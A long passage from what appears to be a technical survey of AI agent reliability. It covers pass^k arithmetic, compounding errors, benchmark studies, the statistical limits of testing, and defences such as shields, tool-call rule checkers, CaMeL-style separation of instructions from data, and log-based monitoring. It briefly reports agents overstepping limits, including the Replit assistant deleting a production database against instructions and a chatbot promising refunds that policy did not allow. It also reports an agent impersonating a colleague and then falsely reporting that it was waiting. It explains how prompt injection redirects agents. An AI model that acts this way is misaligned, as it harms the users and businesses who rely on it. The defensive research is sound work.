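- They gave the model a tool that runs the statistical method. This closed about half the gap in U to the rules that seek out uncertainty.
- They kept the tool but removed past results from the prompt. U rose to about the level of Thompson sampling.

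The last change also removed the tool's option to include or exclude candidates by hand. Separate tests with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 indicate that removing the history accounted for most of the effect.

These models took the actions they described, but the actions yielded little information. This differs from the knowing-doing gap, in which Gemma 2 calculated the right action and then took another. Telling a model to explore is therefore unlikely to be enough, but a separate estimate of uncertainty helps.

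It is less clear that context-stickiness hurts performance, because removing the history had no detectable effect on the scores. With 50 experiments and 1,728 candidates, staying near good results may be sensible, and it works well on some of the datasets. The experiments are good evidence that past results in the prompt keep models from exploring, but they do not show that more exploration would have found better candidates.

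### Which findings still hold

The newest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5.4, from March 2026, so they don't establish how models from the second half of 2026 behave. Some older findings are already out of date. Good models no longer have trouble picking the best average from a list of rewards, and frequency bias had mostly disappeared in the largest Gemma 2 model.

Weak exploration has persisted from GPT-4, in a task with buttons, to GPT-5.4, in a task with chemical reactions. The two tests measured different things, though, and nobody has shown that GPT-5.4 has suffix failures on a simple bandit. The failures Park and colleagues reported involve only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and a newer model might handle the noisy sequence better. The adaptive adversary is a harder test, because recognizing a pattern isn't enough if the adversary sees the agent's probabilities before acting.

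The advice to summarize the history does not always hold. GPT-4 needed a summary on the five-armed bandit. But in one of Park and colleagues' tests, where the losses alternated for a while and then one action became permanently worse, GPT-4 had negative regret with the raw history and much higher regret with a summary, which hid the order of the losses.

### What a finite regret curve can show

A finite experiment can show that an agent has failed. Llama 3.1 8B lost about 90 of a possible 100 over 500 rounds, and later rounds could not undo that loss. With enough runs, an experiment can also show that one agent does better than another on the same problem over the same number of rounds.

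An experiment can't establish how regret grows beyond the tested length. Suppose an agent abandons the best of the five arms for good in 5% of runs and otherwise explores as well as UCB. These failures add at most 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per round to its average regret. After 500 rounds they have added at most 5, which is small next to UCB's regret of 18. After a million rounds they have added about 10,000, while UCB1's total regret is provably at most about 2,200. An experiment with 20 runs also has a 36% chance of never showing this failure.

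Even a longer experiment covers only the prompts and tasks it tests. One of the 32 prompt designs produced good exploration on the five-armed bandit, but replacing its summary with the raw history eliminated that result. GPT-5.4 picked the best ligand almost nine times as often when the prompt hid what the problem was about. UCB1's theorem, by contrast, covers every set of payout rates between 0 and 1, because its proof uses only the rule and the assumption that the rates stay fixed.

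## Repeated trials and records of deployed agents

Nobody can calculate the regret of an agent handling real refund requests, but its successes and failures are easier to observe. Most tests of language-model agents therefore run each task several times and count the successes and failures. The conclusions these counts support depend on how one combines them and on how closely future requests resemble the tests.

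### At least once or every time

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p in each independent run, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ  and  pass^k = pᵏ

where pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. With p = 0.9 and k = 8, pass@8 is practically 100%, while pass^8 is 43%.

Pass@k is useful when software can check the attempts and keep a good one, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests. A shop needs pass^k for its refund agent. It can't run the agent eight times and keep the best result, because the first run may already have paid the customer.

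Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, the estimate is 9/45, or 20%. This is far from 0.9^8, or 43%, but the estimate is correct on average, and a benchmark averages it over many tasks.

One can't calculate a benchmark's pass^k from its average success rate. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and never on the others has a pass^8 of 90%. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of runs on the retail part of τ-bench, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If the tasks had all been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 2%. Claude Opus 5's average success rate of 66.5% in the tests by Li and colleagues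 would likewise imply a pass^20 of 0.03%, but the measured figure was 47.5%. Its failures cluster on particular tasks, so a developer can find those tasks and send them to a person. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that pass^k doesn't show which tasks improved or got worse after a change, and therefore compares agents task by task.

### Errors over a long task

The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a task. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around. The number of steps an agent can complete with success rate s is

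H = ln s / ln p

For s = 50%, this is 69 steps with p = 0.99 and 693 steps with p = 0.999, so a small gain in accuracy per step makes much longer tasks possible. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a similar calculation to working time. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The essay offers this as a baseline, not an established law.

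If errors at different steps are not independent, the accuracy per step is a poor guide to how often an agent completes a task. Suppose again that an agent gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time. If it makes exactly one error in every run, it never completes the task. If it misunderstands the task in one run out of 100, gets every step of that run wrong, and makes no other errors, it completes the task 99% of the time.

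Experiments show that errors do depend on each other. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the prompt. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering did not. One of these, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

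An early error can also persist because nobody corrects it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analyzed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure typically occurred after only 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. The language model Claude labelled the runs, so these percentages are approximate. In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

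*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes in software and computer-use tasks. In the largest category, mistakes in actions, 35% were new and the rest followed from earlier mistakes. Counting every mistake in a failed run therefore overstates how often an agent makes new ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and suggests that runs tend either to go well or to fail completely. Finding out how often an agent completes a long task requires testing it on the whole task.

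### Fifteen models over two years

The most detailed study of this kind is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used the 165 questions in the validation set, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. From the airline part of τ-bench, they used 26 of the 50 tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

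Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature set to zero where possible. In further runs, the researchers paraphrased the instructions, changed the format of data and tools, or made tool calls fail. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result, and had GPT-4o look for rule violations. From all this they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics compare | Main findings |
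|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions and costs across the five runs | Low agreement in outcomes for all models; similar actions, but in varying order |
| Robustness (3) | Accuracy with faults, new formats or paraphrases, relative to normal accuracy | Little effect from faults and formats; large differences between models with paraphrases |
| Predictability (3) | Stated confidence and actual success | Confidence closer to the average success rate in recent models; mixed results on which tasks will fail |
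| Safety (2) | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations in recent models; incorrect charges and refunds are the most common |

The formula for consistent outcomes gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures, so the formula separates consistency from ability. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. With only five runs, the score tends to be too high. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it averages 0.2 because four or five of its five runs often have the same outcome by chance.

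Overall reliability, an average of the first three groups, rose only slightly over the 24 months. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even though accuracy rose steadily on both. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average, which makes sense because their formula gives a safety score of 0.99 to an agent that causes the most serious kind of harm in 1% of tasks.

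Good results on tool failures may be partly due to an easy test. The researchers describe a fault rate of 20%, but in their pseudocode the test software retries a failed call up to three times before reporting an error. With the stated chances of recovery, the agent has to handle an error in only about 2% of calls.

The improvement in confidence is also of limited use. On τ-bench, most agents remained far too confident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had confidence scores that helped at all to identify the tasks they had failed. A shop that wants to send doubtful cases to a person needs scores that can do this.

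Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations of their study. They used two benchmarks and one agent design for each, relied on a language model to judge safety, and chose metrics that others might reasonably replace. Running agents at a temperature of zero may also make them look more consistent than they are in normal use. The τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks. If an agent's results on each task mostly agree between runs, an average of 70% has a 95% margin of error of up to 18 percentage points.

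They also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model is automatically reliable, which would make separate measures redundant. They accept this for a model that is always right, but point out that current models are far from that. Two models with the same accuracy can fail differently, one on a fixed set of tasks and the other unpredictably.

The possible size of such differences depends on the average success rate. If the average is 90%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43% to 90%, but if it is 99.9%, pass^8 must be between 99.2% and 99.9%. The objection therefore holds for almost perfect agents, but not for those in the study. Even an almost perfect score covers only the wording and tools in the test, so an agent that passes may still fail when a customer phrases the request differently.

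### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. The four questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each of the 18 models answered every question six times.

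From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated the probability that a model gets a whole family right in four tries per question, or 16 correct answers in all. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on this stricter measure. The last column below shows what the single-try score would imply if all 16 answers were independent and equally likely to be right:

| Model | Single try | All 16 right | If independent |
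|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The models do better than independence would predict because their errors cluster. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. GPT-6.2 Astra, an extreme case, got 97.8% of single tries right and 97.5% of questions right four times in a row, so it almost always repeats its result on a given question. Repeating a question would reveal almost none of its errors, but asking a slightly different one might reveal some.

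Different models also tend to fail on the same question. In families where at least three models made errors, 61% of the wrong answers were on a single question out of the four, compared with the 43% expected by chance. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. A developer who uses a second model to check the first therefore can't assume that their errors are independent.

These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier group had failed it, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, while few refund requests contain images. Each question also requires a single answer without tools rather than a series of actions. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they would be right 16 times in a row. If their errors were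 independent, they would do so 21% of the time.

The results give some support to the idea that more capable models are also more consistent. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the single-try score rose by 8 percentage points and the stricter score by 24. This is much faster progress than Rabanser and colleagues found, though on a very different kind of test.

### What a run without failures establishes

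Suppose a refund agent handles 300 test requests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. In general, n runs without a failure support a rate below about 3/n:

| Failure rate below | Runs needed without a failure | Time at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 7 hours |
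| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 300 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 runs if none fail and 473 if one does. Showing a failure rate below 0.001% takes about 300,000 runs, even if the agent never fails. In 2024, one τ-bench retail task cost Yao and colleagues about $0.61 for the agent and the simulated customer, so that many runs would have cost about $183,000.

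A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If we initially consider every failure rate equally likely and an agent then handles 300 requests without a failure, the chance that it handles the next 300 without one is 301/601, or about 50%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the requests the agent will get, that the outcomes are independent, and that someone notices every failure. Running one request 300 times shows only how the agent handles that request. Twenty successes in twenty runs of one task, which counts as a full pass under pass^20, support only the conclusion that the agent's failure rate on that task is below 14%.

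### Why testing can't certify extreme reliability

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical tests cannot establish the failure rates that life-critical software requires. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar argument that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that a requirement for some systems to fail less than once in a billion hours prompted their 1993 paper. Supporting a claim that a system meets this requirement takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 342 years.

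One might try to avoid such tests by combining several programs written by different teams. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in ten billion. But Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates. Confirming directly that the two programs fail together so rarely would require 30 billion trials. The shared errors in Humanity's First Exam suggest that independence would be a poor assumption for language models.

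These arguments limit only what testing can show, so an agent might have a failure rate of one in a billion even though no feasible number of trials would establish it. A refund desk can tolerate far more errors than an aircraft, and testing whether its failure rate is below 1% takes less than a day of requests. For the few actions that must never happen, the evidence has to come from something other than testing, such as proofs about the software that checks the agent's actions.

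### Replit and Air Canada

In July 2025, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live production database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues also describe an earlier case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a full-fare ticket to a family funeral and apply for a discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow refunds after travel. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and ordered the airline to pay damages.

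A benchmark like τ-bench would hardly register either failure. If an agent deleted all the airline's records, it would get zero for that task, the same as for entering the wrong number of bags. τ-bench also checks whether the agent's messages contain the required facts, but not whether they also contain false promises, so an agent could give Air Canada's wrong advice and still get full marks if the final database was correct.

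Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have revealed such weaknesses before release, for example by testing whether a ban on deleting data still holds when someone rephrases it. That is plausible if a tester thinks of the right situation, but testers are much less likely to find a weakness by accident. If an agent deletes a database in one run out of 10,000, the chance of seeing this at least once in 130 runs (five for each of 26 tasks) is 1.3%.

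Incidents show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. One deletion in 10,000 sessions would be alarming, while one in ten million might be better than human programmers manage. The news reports don't give the number of times people used the assistant under similar conditions, and people are more likely to report a spectacular failure than a minor one. Even with a reliable count, a single event leaves the rate very uncertain. If one failure occurs in 10,000 sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

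A shop can do better with its own logs, which contain every request, but only if it detects the failures. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs from one collection, a content filter had stopped the agent coordinating the others. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Someone who looked only at the answers would have blamed the agents for bad reasoning. A shop could estimate its failure rate by having people check a random sample of cases, including those that appear to have gone well.

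### When a test result expires

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition is hard to apply to agents because people disagree about what counts as a failure, nobody can list all the requests an agent might get, and the conditions keep changing. A test result is therefore valid only for the model, settings, tools and mix of requests in the test.

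The model can change without any action by the shop. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their exam, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a shop that had tested the old model would have been using a different one. The settings also matter. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of GPT-6.2 Astra, its score for getting all 16 answers right fell from 92% to 74%.

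Tools change when a supplier renames a field or returns dates in a new format. Most models coped well with the changes Rabanser and colleagues tried, but the researchers caution that these were a small subset of the changes agents face in practice.

If only the mix of requests changes, the test results still give a weaker bound on the failure rate. Suppose tests have shown that the failure rate is below 1%, and no kind of request becomes more than five times as common. The failure rate is then below 5%, because each kind of failure also becomes at most five times as common. This bound no longer holds if a new kind of request appears, since the tests contain no information about it, or if a fraudster keeps repeating a request that the agent handles badly. Statistical certificates based on calibration likewise depend on new cases resembling the old ones.

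These changes limit what a shop can learn from its own records. At 1,000 requests a day, the shop needs 300 days without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. If the provider replaces the model every three months, the shop gets only about 90,000 requests with each model, enough to support a rate below about one in 30,000 at best. Older records are still relevant if the new model behaves similarly, but the shop would have to test whether it does.

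## Proofs about the software around an agent

Nobody can prove much about which text a language model will write next. However, the surrounding software carries out actions such as refunds, and it can reject the model's calls. If it runs only the calls that pass a check, every call that takes effect has passed the check, whatever the model wrote. This argument needs no assumption about the model, and it holds from the first request. How useful the guarantee is depends on what the check tests.

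### Shielding

Checking each action individually isn't always enough, because an action that breaks no rule can still make a later violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The paper's solution is a "shield", a program between the agent and its environment that blocks actions that would make a violation unavoidable. Building a shield requires a safety rule and a model of the environment.

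The rule is a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. For example, G(level < 100) requires the water level in a tank to be below 100 liters at every step. A safety rule is one that can only fail at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the failure. "Never pay an unverified customer" is a safety rule, but "Answer every customer eventually" isn't, because a customer who is still waiting may get an answer later.

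The model, called an abstraction, has a limited number of states and lists what might happen after each action, without probabilities. It may include events that never occur in reality, but it must include every event that can occur.

Software uses these two parts to compute the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with every state in which the rule has not yet been broken. It then repeatedly removes states where every available action might lead out of the set, until no such states remain. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results lie in the winning region.

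In the main example by Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent learns to run a hot-water tank using little energy. The tank holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 liters per second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening it when the level is above 93 liters, since 6 more liters might flow in before the agent can close it. Building the shield doesn't require knowing how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent is trying to learn.

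### Verifying identity before a refund

Take the rule "verify identity before issuing a refund". Suppose that the refund tool puts a payment in a queue, that the bank sends it at the end of the next step, and that nobody can cancel it. An identity check may succeed or fail. The table shows what each action can lead to:

| State | Verify identity | Queue a refund | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New request | Verified, or still new | Queued without verification | Closed |
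| Verified | Verified | Closed, properly paid | Closed |
| Queued without verification | Closed if the check succeeds, violation if it fails | Violation | Violation |

At first, the set contains every state except the violation. The software removes "queued without verification" because all three actions in that state might lead to a violation. "New request" stays because two of its actions still have safe results, and the software removes no other states. The winning region therefore consists of "new request", "verified" and "closed".

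The resulting shield blocks a single action, queueing a refund for a new request, one step before any money would move. The customer might have passed the identity check in time, but the shield must also cover the case where they don't.

The agent can never reach a violation, because each request starts in the winning region and every allowed action leads only to states in that region. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this for shields in general. They also prove that a shield always leaves at least one action available and that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction and all observations so far.

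The abstraction here needs only four states and a violation state, although customers can write an enormous number of different messages. Regret bounds grow with the number of states in the real problem, while the size of a shield depends only on the rule and the abstraction. The shield's guarantee also covers every episode, whereas a constrained MDP limits only the average cost. The shield also gives the agent advance knowledge of traps, which no agent can safely learn about by trial and error.

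A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The agent then faces an MDP with fewer actions, and the convergence theorem for Q-learning can still apply to it. Alternatively, the shield can replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. This works even for a finished policy, such as a language model with frozen weights. However, the shield has to stay in place after training because the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions.

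The proof assumes that the abstraction and its labels are accurate. If the identity check accepts a forged document, the state "verified" is wrong and the shield allows the payment. The guarantee from Alshiekh and colleagues also no longer applies once the environment does something the abstraction left out.

### Rules on tool calls

Most checks for language-model agents test the next action against a set of rules without computing a winning region. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent or carry out a fixed action. A rule can also have the language model examine its own plan, but this leaves the decision to the black-box model.

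Wang and colleagues define exactly what a rule does to a run, but their evidence for safety comes from tests. In a simulated household, hand-written rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, such as pouring water on a laptop. The agent completed 54.3% of safe tasks with the rules, down from 58.6% without them. The rules' conditions are ordinary program functions and can be wrong. The rule against pouring, for example, uses a list of objects that are allowed to get wet. Household rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught only 71% of the hazards.

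Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer proofs for their system, Agent-C, in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. Its rules can refer to earlier tool calls and to a shop's records. One rule lets the agent read an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email and that customer owns the order. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the history and translates both the history and the rules into logic. A solver then determines whether any continuation would satisfy all the rules. If none would, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model write another. After a set number of failed attempts, it records an error and does nothing.

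The Agent-C paper proves that if the history complies with the rules and Agent-C allows a call, the history still complies once that call is added. A second theorem covers whole runs, but only those that end normally. If a rule requires a receipt after every refund, for example, an agent could pay the refund, fail to produce the receipt and end with an error. Rules about what must come before an action don't have this weakness.

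Agent-C checks whether a compliant continuation exists, while a shield checks whether the agent can comply whatever happens. In the refund example, a compliant continuation still exists after the agent has queued a payment, because the customer may pass the identity check. A developer using Agent-C therefore has to write the rule about queueing the payment, not about the payment itself. The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the shop's data in the meantime and that the functions that read the data are correct.

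On τ-bench, Agent-C raised the share of runs that complied with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, because a model can try to find an allowed call after one is rejected.

Such repeated attempts can take a lot of compute. If the rules allow a share q of a model's proposals and each proposal is drawn independently, the model needs 1/q attempts on average to produce an allowed one. A rule that excludes 99 proposals in 100 therefore requires about 100 attempts per action. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) uses repeated attempts for an agent that works out the grammar of a file format. One of its rules stops the agent from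 using test data during training. Other rules prescribe a learning strategy and could significantly improve the agent's performance.

### Proving a rule's code correct

A rule written as code may contain bugs. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a request in plain English into a Python function that allows or denies an action. The model also writes a contract stating what must be true before the function runs and what must be true afterwards. The program verifier Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets the contract for every possible input. If the proof fails, the model revises the code.

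A shop might ask for a function that denies any refund above $500 without a manager's approval. The proof would cover every amount and approval status. But at run time, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the amount. If it reads $1,450 as $145, the function correctly allows a refund of $145, but the customer receives $1,450. The contract can also be wrong, and Miculicich and colleagues say a person has to check it.

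VeriGuard stopped every attack in tests covering four kinds of attack on agents and four language models. A simpler defence, in which a language model judges each action directly, also stopped every attack, though agents usually completed fewer tasks with it than with VeriGuard. When VeriGuard's parts were added one by one, the attack success rate reached zero before the formal proof was added. These tests therefore support the system as a whole but don't show that the proof made it safer.

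What happens after a violation had a large effect on task success. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 61.7% of the tasks when nobody attacked it:

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the agent's action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Tell the agent and let it make a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
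| Tell the agent and also block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

The last method works best here, but some models still completed fewer tasks under attack than without one. GPT-4.1 completed 57.1% of the tasks with VeriGuard under attack, compared with 70.1% when there was no attack. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 85.1% and 99.8%.

### Separating instructions from data

An agent reads emails, web pages and documents written by strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker adds text to one of these sources, and the model treats it as an instruction. Training a model to ignore injected instructions doesn't guarantee that it will, so several designs limit what those instructions can affect.

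In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan for it as a short Python program. A second model reads the untrusted documents but can't call any tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how an interpreter runs the program and keeps the second model's extracted text in variables, so that text never reaches the planning model as an instruction.

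Suppose a manager asks an agent to read a complaint and refund the delivery charge it mentions. The plan has three steps: fetch the complaint, extract the charge, and pay it to the customer on record. If the complaint also contains an instruction to email the shop's customer list to someone, that instruction doesn't add a step to the plan.

The complaint can still influence the values in the plan, for instance by giving a charge as $90 when it was $9. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy, which could require, for example, that a refund amount come from the shop's own records.

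Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft developed a related design called FIDES in 2025. It labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality, and anything the agent computes from untrusted data also counts as untrusted. The software blocks a tool call if the labels of its inputs violate a policy. FIDES can also hide untrusted text from the planning model, so reading one suspicious email doesn't make every later step untrusted.

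These designs guarantee that certain data cannot influence certain actions, but not that the plan is sensible or that a number was extracted correctly. Users have to trust the interpreter, the labels and the policies. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, which suits an assistant that works for its user. At a refund desk, the request may come from a fraudster, so the shop needs separate rules about what customers may ask for.

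*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in the AgentDojo benchmark and completes about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that any remaining gap in completed tasks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The gap should be largest for tasks where the right next step depends on what a document says, since the agent makes its plan before reading the document.

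### Safe success rate

An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so a safety figure needs a measure of task success beside it. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, combine the two in the safe success rate:

SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ (1 − Vᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, Rᵢ is 1 if run i achieves its goal, and Vᵢ is 1 if the agent breaks a rule at least once in that run. A run that refunds the right customer without the required confirmation counts as a success but not as a safe success.

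The experiments covered 2,970 episodes of τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The checker was the same language model as the agent, with the rules in its prompt, so it had no proof of correctness. It could reject an action up to three times per turn, after which the software accepted the last proposal anyway. This forced acceptance happened in fewer than 1.5% of the checked episodes.

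In one setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the checker caught 94% of the actions that broke a rule. But the agents hardly ever completed a task within the rules:

| Model and tasks | Success without checker | Success with checker | Safe success without checker | Safe success with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
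| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues correctly conclude that blocking unsafe actions with a checker doesn't make an agent complete its tasks safely. But the checker didn't cause the low rate of safe success, which was just as low without it. The models rarely found an allowed way to finish. The checker did add overhead, which they call the "verifier tax". Together with a separate planning step, it made the agents process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

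Agent-C did far better on the same benchmark, completing 70% to 75% of tasks within the rules. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies define violations differently. But Agent-C used much stronger models and a formal check, which suggests that completing tasks within the rules depends heavily on whether the agent can find another way to do the task after an action is rejected.

### When the rule is wrong

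A proof about a rule is no help if the rule doesn't express what its author meant. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. They consider specification the main bottleneck.

The clearest figures on translation errors come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which language models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o produced valid code in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations described the right problem. About three quarters of its valid translations were therefore wrong, and a planner would have accepted them. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. Both models are old, and current ones may do much better. This type of error is still dangerous, because software that checks a plan against the wrong formal description can approve a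 plan that doesn't solve the intended problem.

Experts can make such errors too. In τ-bench's retail rules, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues translate this into a condition that the payment method either matches the order or has "gift_card" in its name. They call the translation faithful, but the printed condition doesn't check that the gift card exists or belongs to the customer. Another rule or the shop's database may enforce those requirements, but the soundness theorem can't be used to detect the omission because it takes the condition as given.

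Dantas and colleagues also rated the evidence for nine main claims in this field with GRADE, a system from medicine. Seven received the lowest rating, "Very Low", meaning further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. They include the Planetarium result, the 100% compliance of systems such as Agent-C, and the verifier tax, which rests only on the study by Sah and colleagues. The other two received "Moderate". GRADE's own guidelines start observational studies at a lower rating than Dantas and colleagues did, which would reduce those two to "Low".

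They write that enforcement reduces the safe success rate, but in the table above that rate stayed the same or rose in all four settings. The review also missed ten eligible studies, which three of its authors found when they repeated the search in September 2026.

### What a log has to record

Checking a rule about past events also requires a reliable record of them. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing logs are good enough. They checked recorded runs from agent benchmarks with MonPoly, a program that compares a log with rules in temporal logic. Their five general rules require approval before risky actions such as deleting data, sending files or paying money.

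The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the attacks in a second collection, STAC. They also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, the rules would raise more than 400 false alarms for every attack they detected. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

The logs caused the problem because they rarely record approvals and never record times. When a log contains no approvals, the rule "no payment without an earlier approval" flags every payment. The monitor, MonPoly, was not at fault, since on STAC it flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks as two other monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

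Logs also need to record where each value came from. Without this, a $200 payment looks the same whether the account number came from the shop's records or from a stranger's email, but only the second is suspicious. Where the logs contained this information, rules that used it were better at telling attacks from normal work.

The record of where a value came from has to be trustworthy as well. When an attacker could add a line to the text that the check relied on, a simple version of the check missed 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying each value to the lookup that produced it. The fix didn't reduce the number of attacks detected or cause more false alarms. They propose a standard log format with twelve fields. A shop would have to adopt it before its agent goes into service, because nobody can reconstruct information that wasn't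 logged.

### Proofs about code that an agent has written

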